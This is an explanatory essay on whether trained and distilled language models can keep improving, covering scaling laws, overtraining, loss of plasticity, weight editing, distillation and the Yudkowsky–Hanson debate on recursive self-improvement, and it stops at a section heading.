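# Why trained and distilled neural networks are hard to improve, and whether architecture search can keep improving them

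## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights so that its answers improve. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and engineers already use them to help with the code and experiments that go into later models. This has revived the old question of whether an AI system could improve itself, and how fast. One common argument for expecting slow progress is that a fully trained network has little room left to improve, so anyone who wants a better one has to search for new designs, and each gain is harder to find than the one before.

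Suppose a company has a small language model with a billion weights. Its engineers trained it on all the text they could get, until more training made almost no difference. They then trained it to imitate a much larger model, until that stopped helping too. Now they give the model access to its own files and ask it to improve itself. More of the same training will do very little, and the engineers have no more text to give it. The model can suggest a new design for the network or a new way of training it, but somebody then has to pay for a training run to test the suggestion. Or it can leave the network alone and write better software around it, such as a tool for checking its answers.

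### Loss, training and distillation

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the surprise of that token is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit if p was one half, 2 bits if p was one quarter, and close to 0 if p was close to 1. The average surprise over a body of text is the model's *loss*, which training reduces.

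The standard way to push it down is *gradient descent*. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step downhill and repeats:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. After enough steps, the loss almost stops falling. A *converged network* is one that has reached this point under its current architecture, data, objective and training schedule. Changing any of these can make the loss start falling again or give training a different loss to reduce.

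The *architecture* is the fixed plan of the network's layers and connections. The *training algorithm* consists of the objective, the update rule and the schedule that together produce the weights. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that engineers choose before training. Some hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, belong to the architecture, and others, such as the learning rate, belong to the training algorithm. Yang (2026), in slides for a doctoral defence at Stanford, summarised the relationship in one line of pseudocode, in which the AI system is the output of a learning algorithm applied to a training signal. Much of the argument depends on the fact that the weights are a product of other choices.

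*Distillation* means training a student network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, while the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might put most of its probability on Canberra, a little on Sydney and practically none on "banana", and the student learns from all three probabilities. The essay *AI self-improvement is possible* (2023) describes the more likely errors as "good wrong answers" that help the student organise what it has learned.

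A *harness* is the code around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. For example, a simple harness might let a model run the code it has written, read the error message and try again, without changing the model's weights.

### What the model can change, and at what cost

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, classify self-improvement by whether it changes the parameters (weights), training data, objective, architecture or overall code. By their account, researchers in the 2010s mostly let training change the weights and kept everything else fixed. Developers of leading systems now routinely use models to generate training data and judge answers, but at the end of 2025 Weston and Foerster still described AI's redesign of architectures and code as "in its infancy". For the small model in the example, it helps to count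 the objective as part of the training algorithm and to separate code that makes the network run faster from code that gives it better tools.

| Layer | Example of a change | What it costs to get the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training steps, or direct edits to the numbers | Some extra training; edits are cheap to make, but good ones are hard to find |
| Data | New, cleaner or machine-generated examples | Producing the data, then further training or a fresh run |
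| Architecture | Different layers or connections | Small trials, then usually a full training run from the start |
| Training algorithm | A new objective, update rule or schedule | A fresh run, or further training of the existing weights |
| Systems code | Faster routines for the chips | Writing and checking the code; no retraining |
| Harness | Better prompts, memory or tools | Running the model on test tasks; no retraining |

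These changes differ greatly in how much effort they take. Harness changes take so little that, as Schmid describes in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI agents can already inspect their failed runs, edit their own tools and instructions, test the result and keep what works. The difficulty in editing the weights directly is knowing which numbers to change, since changing them in a file takes almost no time. Some researchers have trained one network to generate the weights of another, but *AI self-improvement is possible* reports that this has been difficult to get working well.

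A new architecture is among the changes that take the most compute. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimated how much ("foom" is slang in this debate for a sudden explosion of capability). In his account, a round of self-improvement means designing a better architecture or learning algorithm and then training a new system, so a round takes at least as long as the training run. He guessed that training a system of human-level ability takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that each further level takes ten times as many. All the world's high-end AI chips, about a million by his count, could do roughly 10²⁶ operations in a day. A week on all those chips would not quite reach one level above human at his upper estimate, while at his lower estimate he allowed for perhaps three.

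That chip count is for 2023 and is too low now, and a "level" is loosely defined. The structure of the estimate is sounder than its numbers, but it holds only if every round needs a large run. A commenter on Cannell's essay disputed this, expecting large runs to be rare and most rounds to consist of training existing networks further and combining them into larger systems. Trials can also be very small. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an agent edit the training code of a small language model and gives each version five minutes on one chip. *AutoResearch Explorer* puts this at about a hundred experiments a night. A change that wins a five-minute trial may not win in a run of several weeks.

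### The six premises

With these terms the argument goes as follows. The last line is its conclusion.

1. A converged network is near the best that its weights can do in its present setting.
2. Distillation removes most of the slack that remains.
3. Further gains therefore need a new architecture or a new training algorithm.
4. The search for new architectures and training algorithms has diminishing returns.
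5. One gain does not make the next one sufficiently easier.
6. So rapid gains are unlikely.

Premise 3 could be false even if premises 1 and 2 are true, because a model has six layers that can be changed and premise 3 mentions only two. A defender of the argument can answer that the engineers in the example have already used all the data, and that faster code or a better harness doesn't improve the network. That is a fair reply, but it limits the conclusion to gains in the network, while most people who worry about rapid progress care about what the whole system can do, including the harness. The reply also leaves open whether a model can produce useful training material of its own, since "all the data" meant all the text the engineers could get.

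The argument also depends heavily on the word "sufficiently" in premise 5. Suppose each gain takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, and each gain makes the researcher, human or machine, 1.2 times as productive. Each round then takes 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If the two numbers are swapped, each round takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first round takes a year, the second takes under ten months, and the entire endless series fits into five years, although no real process would continue like that forever. Returns diminish in both cases, so premise 4 cannot support the conclusion alone. Whether progress slows down or speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how much each idea helps in finding the next.

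Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, defends a current version of premises 5 and 6 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expects models to become central to the development of later models, but with friction throughout, and with more loss and repetition as a developer puts more agents and computation on a problem. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. Lambert still expects socially destabilising changes within a few years, so accepting the conclusion does not require thinking that the gains will be small.

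### Seed AI

The argument responds to the older idea of a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such a system would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or learned to build new infrastructure for itself. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* adds that the program would probably start out with very little intelligence. The usual name for the process is recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some writers use that name for any feedback from models to better models, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce runaway improvement.

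Yudkowsky set out the case at length in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One of his examples is an AI that stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm X. Finding a better algorithm than X is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI succeeds, it can install the result in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the interest is spent each year, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, whereas if it is reinvested, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives an exponential curve. He used the comparison to argue that the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked, though he did not think an equation this simple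 could describe a real AI.

Yudkowsky also conceded much of what premises 4 and 5 assert. A compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, can be set to optimise its own code, but it becomes perhaps 50 per cent faster once and never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify some of its own problem-solving rules, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He attributed both failures to the programs having far too little intelligence to keep going. He thought a more intelligent system would most likely pass the point at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and would then improve dramatically within weeks or hours. Steady progress at a human pace would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and he saw no reason to expect one.

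His evidence that returns need not diminish came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human body size, and the steps from early hominids to modern humans did not take natural selection progressively longer. If a blind search found better brains at a steady or rising rate, an intelligent search should do at least as well.

Hanson used a different precedent. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although a self-improving group could hardly hope for a better start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands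 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Premise 5 draws heavily on this view.

Both cases are analogies, and each has an obvious weakness. Evolution was not limited by the cost of training runs, and Engelbart's tools helped people think without changing their brains.

### Weights as compiled code

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made the original picture of seed AI look out of date. Yudkowsky had imagined a program that reads its own code, finds the flaws and fixes them. But most of what a modern network can do depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Forum members who doubted that the idea of seed AI still held argued that a network has no tidy modules to inspect and would find it very hard to locate and repair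 a flaw in its own weights. Feedback would still be possible in a less dramatic form, in which each model helps people train its successor and every step requires an expensive training run.

The main reply to the sceptics is that they are looking at the weights when they should be looking at the training program. Weights resemble compiled code, the unreadable file that a compiler produces from a programmer's source. Programmers improve software by changing the source and compiling it again, not by editing the compiled file. In deep learning, the source is the training program, which is the code that defines the architecture, gathers the data, runs the training and puts the finished network to use, and training is the compiler. Karpathy had drawn much the same analogy in his essay *Software 2.0*, which Willison (2022) quotes, except that he counted the dataset itself as source code.

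This source code can be short. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits a dataset loader, a small network of the same general type as GPT-2, the update rule and the training loop into 200 lines of plain Python, and describes everything beyond that as "just efficiency". An AI that can program could read and edit 200 lines, so the reply answers the claim that a neural network has nothing legible to improve. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about training time, since an ordinary compiler finishes in seconds or minutes and a large training run can take months.

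The sceptics answered that editing the source may not gain much. Capability rises more slowly than computation, a pattern researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws, and the sceptics doubted that any improvement to the training program would change this. Even if they are right, a training program that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation is worth as much as ten times the hardware, and several such improvements multiply. We therefore can't conclude much from the scaling laws until someone measures how many of these improvements remain and how hard they are to find.

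Some people take the human brain as proof that many improvements to learning algorithms remain to be found. *AI self-improvement is possible* argues that humans learn by better algorithms, because language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and are still worse than people at many things. Cannell also compared the brain with language models, but concluded that a dramatically better approach is unlikely to be found. He estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁵ operations over the years in which it learns, close to the estimates for training GPT-4. The two claims are compatible, because one concerns data and the other computation. The gap in data matters more for the small model whose engineers have run out of text. The brain's ability to learn from so little suggests that a much better training algorithm exists, but doesn't indicate how long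 it would take to find.

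## What it means for a network to have converged

According to Premise 1, a converged network is near the best that its weights can do in its present setting. A nearly flat loss curve doesn't prove this, though it makes the premise easy to believe. After its steep early drop, the curve may flatten because the weights have reached a point where no small change helps, or because the engineers have turned down the learning rate, used up their computing budget or run out of text. People call the network "converged" in all four cases, but the room for improvement differs greatly between them.

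### Stationary points and learning-rate schedules

In mathematics, gradient descent converges when it reaches a *stationary point*, a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero. The update rule then stops changing the weights. This condition is local, so a very different set of weights might still be much better.

Training at a constant learning rate doesn't usually reach a stationary point. Suppose the loss is a bowl-shaped function of a single weight w, L = ½hw², where a larger h means steeper sides. The slope is hw, so one step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. Each step lands closer to the bottom of the bowl if h is less than 2/η, but overshoots so far that it lands further away if h is greater than 2/η. In a real network the steepest curvature, called the *sharpness*, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then stays near that value. Rofin,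 Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe this "edge of stability" and caution that nobody has proved it for language models, whose training uses random batches of text and update rules that adjust to the curvature. A language model's pretraining, its main run on a huge body of general text, "rarely converges in practice", according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

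Much of the flattening in the loss at the end of a run comes from the learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards zero late in training, and very small steps barely change the loss, wherever the weights are. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Two of the schedules were identical until the last phase, when one lowered the learning rate to zero and the other kept it constant. Lowering it cut the final loss on held-out text by 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger one. So a run at a constant learning rate can look finished even though lowering the rate would still reduce the loss substantially.

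### A formula for the loss

To see how much room is left when the money or the text runs out, we need a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this scaling law to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

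N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite network, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N weights does worse than the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the network has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The loss is surprise measured with natural logarithms, in units called nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

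The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the size term is 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Doubling the tokens doubles the computation and multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which lowers the total loss of 1.94 by about 0.03, or 1.5 per cent.

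These constants need checking, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs by reading the position and colour of the dots in a published plot, and then fitted the law again. They found two problems. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped before it converged, as members of the original team later confirmed. The three sets of constants give these results for Chinchilla:

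| Constants | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Total loss | Fall from doubling the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.029 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 0.025 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 0.017 |

The total hardly changes from row to row, but the refit moves much of it from the data term to the floor. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor under the rounded constants, but only about 0.16 above it under the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.03 for E. An estimate of how far a network's loss is above the floor can therefore be off by a third or more, even when the formula predicts the loss quite well.

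The refit also explains why engineers might stop a run while the loss is still falling. Doubling either Chinchilla's weights or its training tokens would double the computation and lower the loss by about 0.017. When the two options are equally good, the computation is well divided between size and data, and the run is *compute-optimal*. For Chinchilla this happens at about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found to be robust. Training for longer would lower the loss further, but a developer with more money could lower it more by spending the money on both a bigger network and more text.

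The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train small models well past it because small models cost less to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. A compute-optimal network is thus far from converged in any mathematical sense.

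Confusing these kinds of stopping has wasted computation. A 2020 study of scaling advised developers with ten times more computation to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later traced part of the error in this advice to the study's use of a single learning-rate schedule for every model. The loss midway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so the shorter runs looked worse than they should have. After the 2020 study, several developers trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

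A network can also stop improving because the engineers run out of data. The formula assumes that all the text is fresh, so D stops growing once they have used all of theirs. They can repeat the text, but eventually the network starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text stops improving while its loss on the repeated text keeps falling. The engineers with the billion-weight model are in this position. Because their network is so small, its size term under the refit is about 0.36, more than four times Chinchilla's, and no amount of ordinary text would remove it.

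This is the best support the formula gives for premise 1. A small transformer trained in the usual way has a floor above E, and the last improvements towards that floor take a lot of compute. But A and α describe one family of networks trained with one general recipe. A better architecture or training algorithm would have different constants, and we can't use the formula to predict how much better they could be.

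### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall in loss of 0.02 or 0.03 can reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most are either easy for any decent model or close to unpredictable. Suppose one token in every 200 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to raise the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, which lowers the average over all tokens by about 0.02. The loss curve would barely move, although the model would now answer correctly half the time instead of almost never. A fall of the same size could also come from tiny improvements on thousands of common words, which nobody would notice.

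Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher are a real example. The two models took about the same amount of computation to train. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The scaling law predicts a loss for Chinchilla that is lower by about 0.03 under the refit, or about 0.06 under the rounded constants. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The engineers got this gain by making the network a quarter of the size and training it on over four times as much text, without inventing a new kind of layer.

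Loss does not convert into ability at a fixed rate, though. In the experiments by Yano and colleagues, the models that kept a constant learning rate had losses 0.07 and 0.13 higher than the best of the others. After *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, the same models scored slightly higher on average across three benchmarks, by 0.3 points for the small model and 1.1 points for the large one.

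### Long training can make a network harder to change

Springer and colleagues found a more striking case of this. They took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, from different stages of its pretraining, and fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the later copies were better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not find it in the larger OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

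All the copies of OLMo-1B came from one run, so they differed in their learning rates as well as in how much text they had been trained on. To separate the two, the team trained small models of 15 million to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The same noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. At first the benefit of extra training outweighed the added damage, but beyond a certain point more training made the noisy models worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others.

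A standard approximation helps explain why a well-trained network can be fragile. If Δ is a small change to the weights, then

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is a table of the loss's curvatures. Late in training the gradient is small, so the last term dominates. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this to argue that the damage from fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the original loss curves in that direction. Two networks with the same loss can differ greatly in this respect.

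If sharpness is the problem, how training ends may matter more than the number of tokens. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of saved copies of five language models. In two of them, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of these two, SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning also began to destroy more of the model's earlier abilities at that point. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining mainly to the falling learning rate, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. This explanation may be incomplete, because the rate fell to zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models, and longer runs still produced more fragile ones. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two results may be compatible.

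Watts and colleagues, including some of the researchers who first reported overtraining, tried to reduce the fragility with an update rule that steers training towards weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. On a model with 60 million weights, this reduced the damage from fine-tuning on computer code by 80 per cent. They then took an existing billion-weight model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with the new rule. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it lost 31 per cent less of its earlier abilities than it did with the standard recipe for that stage. The extra training was little more than 1 per cent of the original run, so engineers can repair some of the fragility without starting again.

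Overtrained models lose old skills when they learn new ones. A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the networks had to tell apart two kinds of object. The tasks did not get harder on average. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on the early ones, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot got better at walking over the first 3 million or so time steps and then got worse, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million time steps it failed every time.

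Both experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The team trained the models on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens, and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, though the effect was small and the larger models got faster at first. The slowdown also appeared in three of the smallest models when the team mixed all eight languages from the start, so abrupt changes of language were not the cause. A falling learning rate was not the cause either, since the team kept the rate constant after a short warm-up.

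Larger models trained on more tokens before the decline began, but the increase was less than proportional to their size. The team's fitted formula predicts that the decline starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. By that estimate, Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is already past that point. But the estimate for 7 billion weights is for a model more than twenty times larger than any the team tested, and a measurable slowdown may not be serious.

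These findings partly support the argument for slow progress. Dohare and colleagues note that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch, which is the expensive kind of round Cannell's estimate assumed. But they also found ways to prevent loss of plasticity. One was to pull the weights gently towards zero during training. Another was *continual backpropagation*, which occasionally resets the network's least useful units to fresh random values. In their experiments, networks trained in this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the tests ran. Loss of plasticity therefore looks like a fault in the standard training algorithm, though researchers have yet to show how well these remedies work on large language models.

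### Editing the weights directly

If more training has stopped helping, a system might try to inspect its own weights and change them. It could find useful changes by nudging one weight at a time and measuring the loss, but a network with 70 billion weights would need 70 billion runs. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute the gradient, finds the slope of the loss with respect to every weight using one forward run and one backward pass. Together these take roughly three times as much computation as the forward run alone. This is the baseline for any other way of finding good edits.

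Some forum sceptics argued, with good reason, that a system could not predict the right edits without calculating a gradient or something equivalent. If two companies start with identical copies of a network, and one wants it to learn Vietnamese law while the other wants Brazilian law, they need different edits, so nobody could find those edits by studying the weights alone. The editor also needs information about the desired behaviour and a way to tell how each weight affects it, which a gradient provides.

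AI systems might learn to predict the effects of edits, much as they learned to predict how proteins fold. The protein systems learned from a large store of measured structures, so a system that predicts edits would need many measured edits to learn from. To be worth using, it would also have to use less compute than backpropagation. Near a stationary point, the gradient of the original loss is close to zero, so small edits can reduce that loss only slightly and will often increase it. Any large improvement would require a large change to the weights or a different objective.

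Weight averaging improves a network without computing new gradients, but it achieves much the same thing as lowering the learning rate. Late in a run at a high learning rate, the weights bounce around, and averaging several saved copies cancels out some of the bouncing. In the bowl L = ½hw², for example, copies at w = 1 and w = −1 each have a loss of ½h, while their average, w = 0, has a loss of zero. More generally, in a bowl-shaped loss, averaging k copies with independent errors leaves only 1/k of the excess loss.

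The averaged copies usually need to come from the same run, or at least from the same pretrained network, because networks with different random starts tend to arrange their units differently and their average is typically useless. All the information in the average also comes from gradients already computed. Averaging only removes the bouncing, so it stops helping once the bouncing has gone.

Model editing is more precise. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W, and that the input k stands for "the capital of Australia". If the layer's output leads the network to answer "Sydney", an editor can replace W with

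W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

where v is an output that leads to "Canberra". The new matrix turns k into v exactly, and it leaves any input at right angles to k unchanged. Inputs that partly overlap with k will shift a little, which is how an edit to one fact can disturb others. To make this edit, somebody has to run the network to find k, search for a suitable v (usually by gradient descent) and know that the capital is Canberra. The method is a cheap way to install a fact that the editor already has, but it doesn't discover anything.

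Continual backpropagation comes closest to improving a network by inspecting it. It measures how active each unit is and how strongly it influences the next layer, then resets the units that contribute least. A reset unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers until further training changes those weights. Resetting units therefore makes the network easier to improve but doesn't immediately improve it.

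Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if "present setting" means a fixed architecture, dataset, objective and schedule, and if training continued until it stopped improving the network. Most language models stop training before that point because their schedule or budget runs out. The floor E is specific to a particular body of text and the objective of predicting it, so it is not a general limit on ability. A network that reached E on internet text would predict that text as well as possible, including its mistakes, but might still be poor at proving theorems.

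## What distillation removes and what it leaves

After the engineers had trained their billion-weight model until further training stopped helping, they distilled it from a larger one. Premise 2 is that distillation achieves most of the improvement that was still possible after ordinary training. If this is true, no other network of the same size and design should do much better. To test it, we need to measure how much a student gains from training on the teacher's probabilities.

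### The distillation loss

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a *temperature* T to this conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i. At T = 1 the formula gives the network's usual probabilities, and a higher T spreads them more evenly. The student then trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

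L = (1 − λ) H(y, q) + λT² H(p_T, q_T)

H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ ln bᵢ is the average surprisal when a network predicts b and the answers occur with probabilities a. The hard label y puts all the probability on the correct answer, and q is the student's prediction at T = 1. The *soft targets* p_T are the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, q_T is the student's prediction at the same temperature, and λ is the weight on imitating the teacher. Raising T scales the slopes of the second loss by roughly 1/T², so multiplying that loss by T² keeps the two losses in balance.

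Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a BMW. A network is unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot.

| Answer | Hard label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 100% | 99.75% | 78.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0% | 0.25% | 17.5% |
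| Carrot | 0% | 0.0006% | 3.9% |

A student might give BMW just as high a probability but give truck and carrot 0.12 per cent each. The hard label can't correct this, because it pushes both wrong scores down by the same tiny amount. At T = 4 the student gives BMW 72.7 per cent and the other two 13.6 per cent each, so the soft targets push the truck's score up and the carrot's score down. They push the carrot's score about 300 times as strongly as the hard label does. Soft targets also identify difficult images. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that if a teacher gives two classes high probabilities, the image may lie near the boundary between them.

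Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because its bias for the answer "3", a single number, was far too low. After the team raised that number, the student misread only 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

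Their speech-recognition experiment is closer to premise 2, because the student was no smaller than the network it was compared with. An ordinary network classified 58.9 per cent of short slices of sound correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks, each with a different random start, raised this to 61.1 per cent. A single network with the same architecture, distilled from the ten using the same recordings, reached 60.8 per cent. Ordinary training had therefore left some slack, and distillation removed part of it. The practical gain was small, as word errors fell only from 10.9 to 10.7 per cent. The comparison also doesn't show how much slack remained, because ten networks of one kind are not the best possible teacher.

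### When distillation beats ordinary training

Language models have much larger training sets, which makes ordinary training a stronger competitor. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They used soft targets alone (λ = 1) and found that a temperature of 1 worked best. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss L_S:

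L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss on real text, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on D tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants, different from those in the earlier formula for ordinary training. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, so a very large student with unlimited text ends up at the teacher's loss.

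The formula predicted the losses in the experiments to within about 1 per cent. It shows that the teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. However, some students in the experiments had a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula as printed can't produce because everything it adds to L_T is positive.

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. Lowering L_T reduces the first term of the formula but increases the rest, because a stronger teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose that lowering the teacher's loss from 2.6 to 2.4 nats widens the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's loss still falls, from 2.70 to 2.55. If lowering the teacher's loss further to 2.3 widens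 the gap to 0.30, the student's loss rises to 2.60.

An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that such a rule is a special case that applies when the teachers are compute-optimal. In general, the best teacher depends on how well each network learns, which depends on its training as well as its size. The strongest available model may therefore be the wrong teacher.

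Distillation also has to pay for the teacher. A network uses about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, or six in training. Take a student with 1 billion weights that learns from 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion weights:

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ |

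Running the teacher takes more than twice as much computation as training the student, and training the teacher takes nearly ten times as much. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always produces a better student than distillation if the teacher's training counts toward the total computation and only one student is needed. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation can produce a better student, but only up to a certain amount of computation or text. Beyond that point, ordinary training does just as well. The point comes later for larger students.

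This may be why developers disagree about distillation. Busbridge and colleagues note that it produced better models than ordinary training for Google's Gemma family and Apple's models, but that another team reported worse results. Which method works better depends on the compute budget and the teacher.

These results give premise 2 some support, because distillation gets a small network close to the lowest loss its size allows sooner than ordinary training does, especially when text is scarce. But it doesn't reduce that minimum. With unlimited text, ordinary training reaches it, and distillation does so only with the right teacher. A student can also stop improving because it has reached its teacher's limits. The point at which a network has been "distilled until it stopped helping" therefore depends on the particular teacher and student, and returning to ordinary text might lower the loss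 further.

### Storage, rounding and pruning

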